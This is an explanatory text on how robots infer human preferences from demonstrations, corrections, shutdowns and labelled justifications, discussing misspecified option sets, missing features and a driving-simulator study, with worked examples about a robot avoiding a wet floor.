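A robot can mistake a person's physical limits for recklessness. Suppose someone walks past a patch of water on the way to the door five times because the dry route includes a high step they can't climb with their bad knee. If the robot assumes they could have taken either route, it will treat the walks as strong evidence that they don't mind water, just as it would for someone who hadn't noticed the patch. The walks are no evidence of that, because this person would have gone past the water however much they disliked it. If the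 robot then carried them to the door, it would take them past the water, even though it could easily manage the step.

In simulations, researchers measured how much reward a robot lost by using a wrong list of the person's options instead of the real one. If both lists included the best option and the robot's list only added extra ones, the mistake did no harm on average. If the person lacked the best option but the robot assumed they had it, the average loss was 0.23. The average rose to 2.06 if the robot's list also left out some of the person's real options, with a worst case of 24.7. The median loss was zero in every group, so most mistakes made no difference, but a few caused large losses.

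The researchers suggest erring towards a long list of options, which makes the worst mistake less likely. This would not help the person with the bad knee, because the robot's list is already too long. The researchers also chose most of the lists in their simulations at random, so the results don't show how often real people lack an option that a designer would expect them to have.

### Blaming the wrong feature

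The robot may also be unable to represent what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's features don't include height above the table, an ordinary learning method will still pick the available preference that fits the push best.

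To solve this, they estimate β along with the preference, much as Fisac and colleagues did when predicting people's movements, and they apply the method to a robot arm. A low β then means that none of the available preferences explains the person's behaviour well, and the robot learns less from it.

β is less useful for detecting a missing feature if a feature the robot can detect also explains the demonstrations. Suppose a robot can detect the colour of the floor but not water, and the person avoids a puddle on blue tiles by taking a route with no blue tiles. A dislike of blue tiles explains the detours as well as a dislike of water does, so β stays high and the robot is confident in the wrong explanation. In the next room, it will avoid a dry blue floor and walk through a puddle on a wooden one.

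Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to be worse for robots with more features, because they have more ways to explain any one demonstration. The remedy is more varied demonstrations. If the person later takes a short cut across dry blue tiles, colour cannot explain both walks, and β falls. The robot can then detect that its model is missing something, but not that the missing feature is water.

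### Corrections, comparisons and shutdowns

People also react to what a robot does, and these reactions are more direct evidence of what they want from it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a robot can interpret many kinds of behaviour with the same formula:

P(c) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′))).

This is the Boltzmann rule with two additions. The sum runs over a set of options c′ that the person could have chosen instead of c. The function ψ, called the grounding, maps each option to something the robot would do, because a push or a word has no reward of its own. The table applies the rule to a robot heading for the wet patch.

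| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Walks around the patch | Taken any other route | The routes |
| Picks one of two videos | Picked the other video | The routes in the videos |
| Pushes the robot sideways | Pushed it in any other way | Its planned route, bent smoothly to fit each push |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | Stopping there or finishing the route |
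| Says "Avoid the water" | Given another instruction | The average of all routes that fit each instruction |

Switching a robot off can be stronger evidence of a safety preference than taking a detour. Suppose reaching the door is worth 20 steps to the person, and the robot carrying them has 3 steps left and a 1 in 10 chance of getting their foot wet. Letting it continue is worth 20 − 3 − 0.1w, where w is the penalty for a wet foot, and stopping for good is worth 0, so switching it off is better only if w is greater than 170. A detour that avoids the same risk shows only that w is greater than 20, because the person gives up 2 steps instead of the whole trip.

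This depends on what the person thought would happen next. If they meant to restart the robot, step back and take the dry way, stopping would add only 7 steps. Stopping would then be worth 13, and w would only have to exceed 40. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may get an unstated set of options wrong, and it could do so here by misjudging what the person expected. Like McPherson and colleagues' supervisors, the person may also be mistaken about what the robot can do.

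Because one formula models all these choices, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that the same reward explains all of them, which Basu and colleagues' results call into question. A person whose own walks imply a penalty of 15 steps may switch off a robot when doing so implies a penalty of more than 170. A robot using the formula can only treat one of these choices as a mistake or infer a penalty between the two, but the person may want more caution from a machine than from themselves. A robot that acts on their behalf should probably give the shutdown more weight than the walks.

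### Asking people for their reasons

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people to justify their comparisons. Their method, DROPJ, first learns a simulator from recordings of earlier driving in a car-racing game. A person drives in the simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, which can't hurt anyone. They then watch pairs of short clips from these drives. They say whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which they prefer, so the justification is a label rather than an explanation in their own words.

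The labels determine how strongly the robot weighs each preference. If both clips are safe, the robot learns a reward under which a Boltzmann planner would choose the preferred clip 75% of the time, which requires a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. If only one clip is safe, the target is 100%, which no finite difference can reach, so training keeps increasing the difference. Because the designers choose these targets, the robot can learn from the labels which preferences are about safety, but not how bad the person thinks it is to leave the road.

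After 500 comparisons, the car trained with justifications spent significantly less time on the grass than the cars trained without them. It slowed down for bends that the others often took too fast. It also scored significantly lower than one of the others, so driving more safely reduced its performance somewhat. Giving justifications added little work. Each comparison took 7.9 seconds with them and 7.1 to 7.4 seconds without.

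Most of the feedback came from one person. When a second person labelled the same clips, the two disagreed on about 2% of the comparisons that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others, excluding clips that either skipped. The car trained by the second labeller also stayed off the grass but drove closer to the edge, probably because this labeller had counted most borderline clips as safe. This suggests that the method can learn an individual's safety limit, though two people are too few to be sure.

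In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the labeller chose the most serious problem from a fixed list. The designers could make the car more careful about one danger by raising that danger's target relative to the others, but this usually made the car less careful about another. With a slightly higher target for grass than for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes.

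If a person says they prefer the dry route because of the water, the robot can rule out explanations that their detour alone couldn't, such as the blue tiles or the notice on the far wall. But the person can only give that reason if the designers included water in the list of options. People may also be wrong about their reasons, since around half of the participants in Basu and colleagues' study couldn't identify their own driving.
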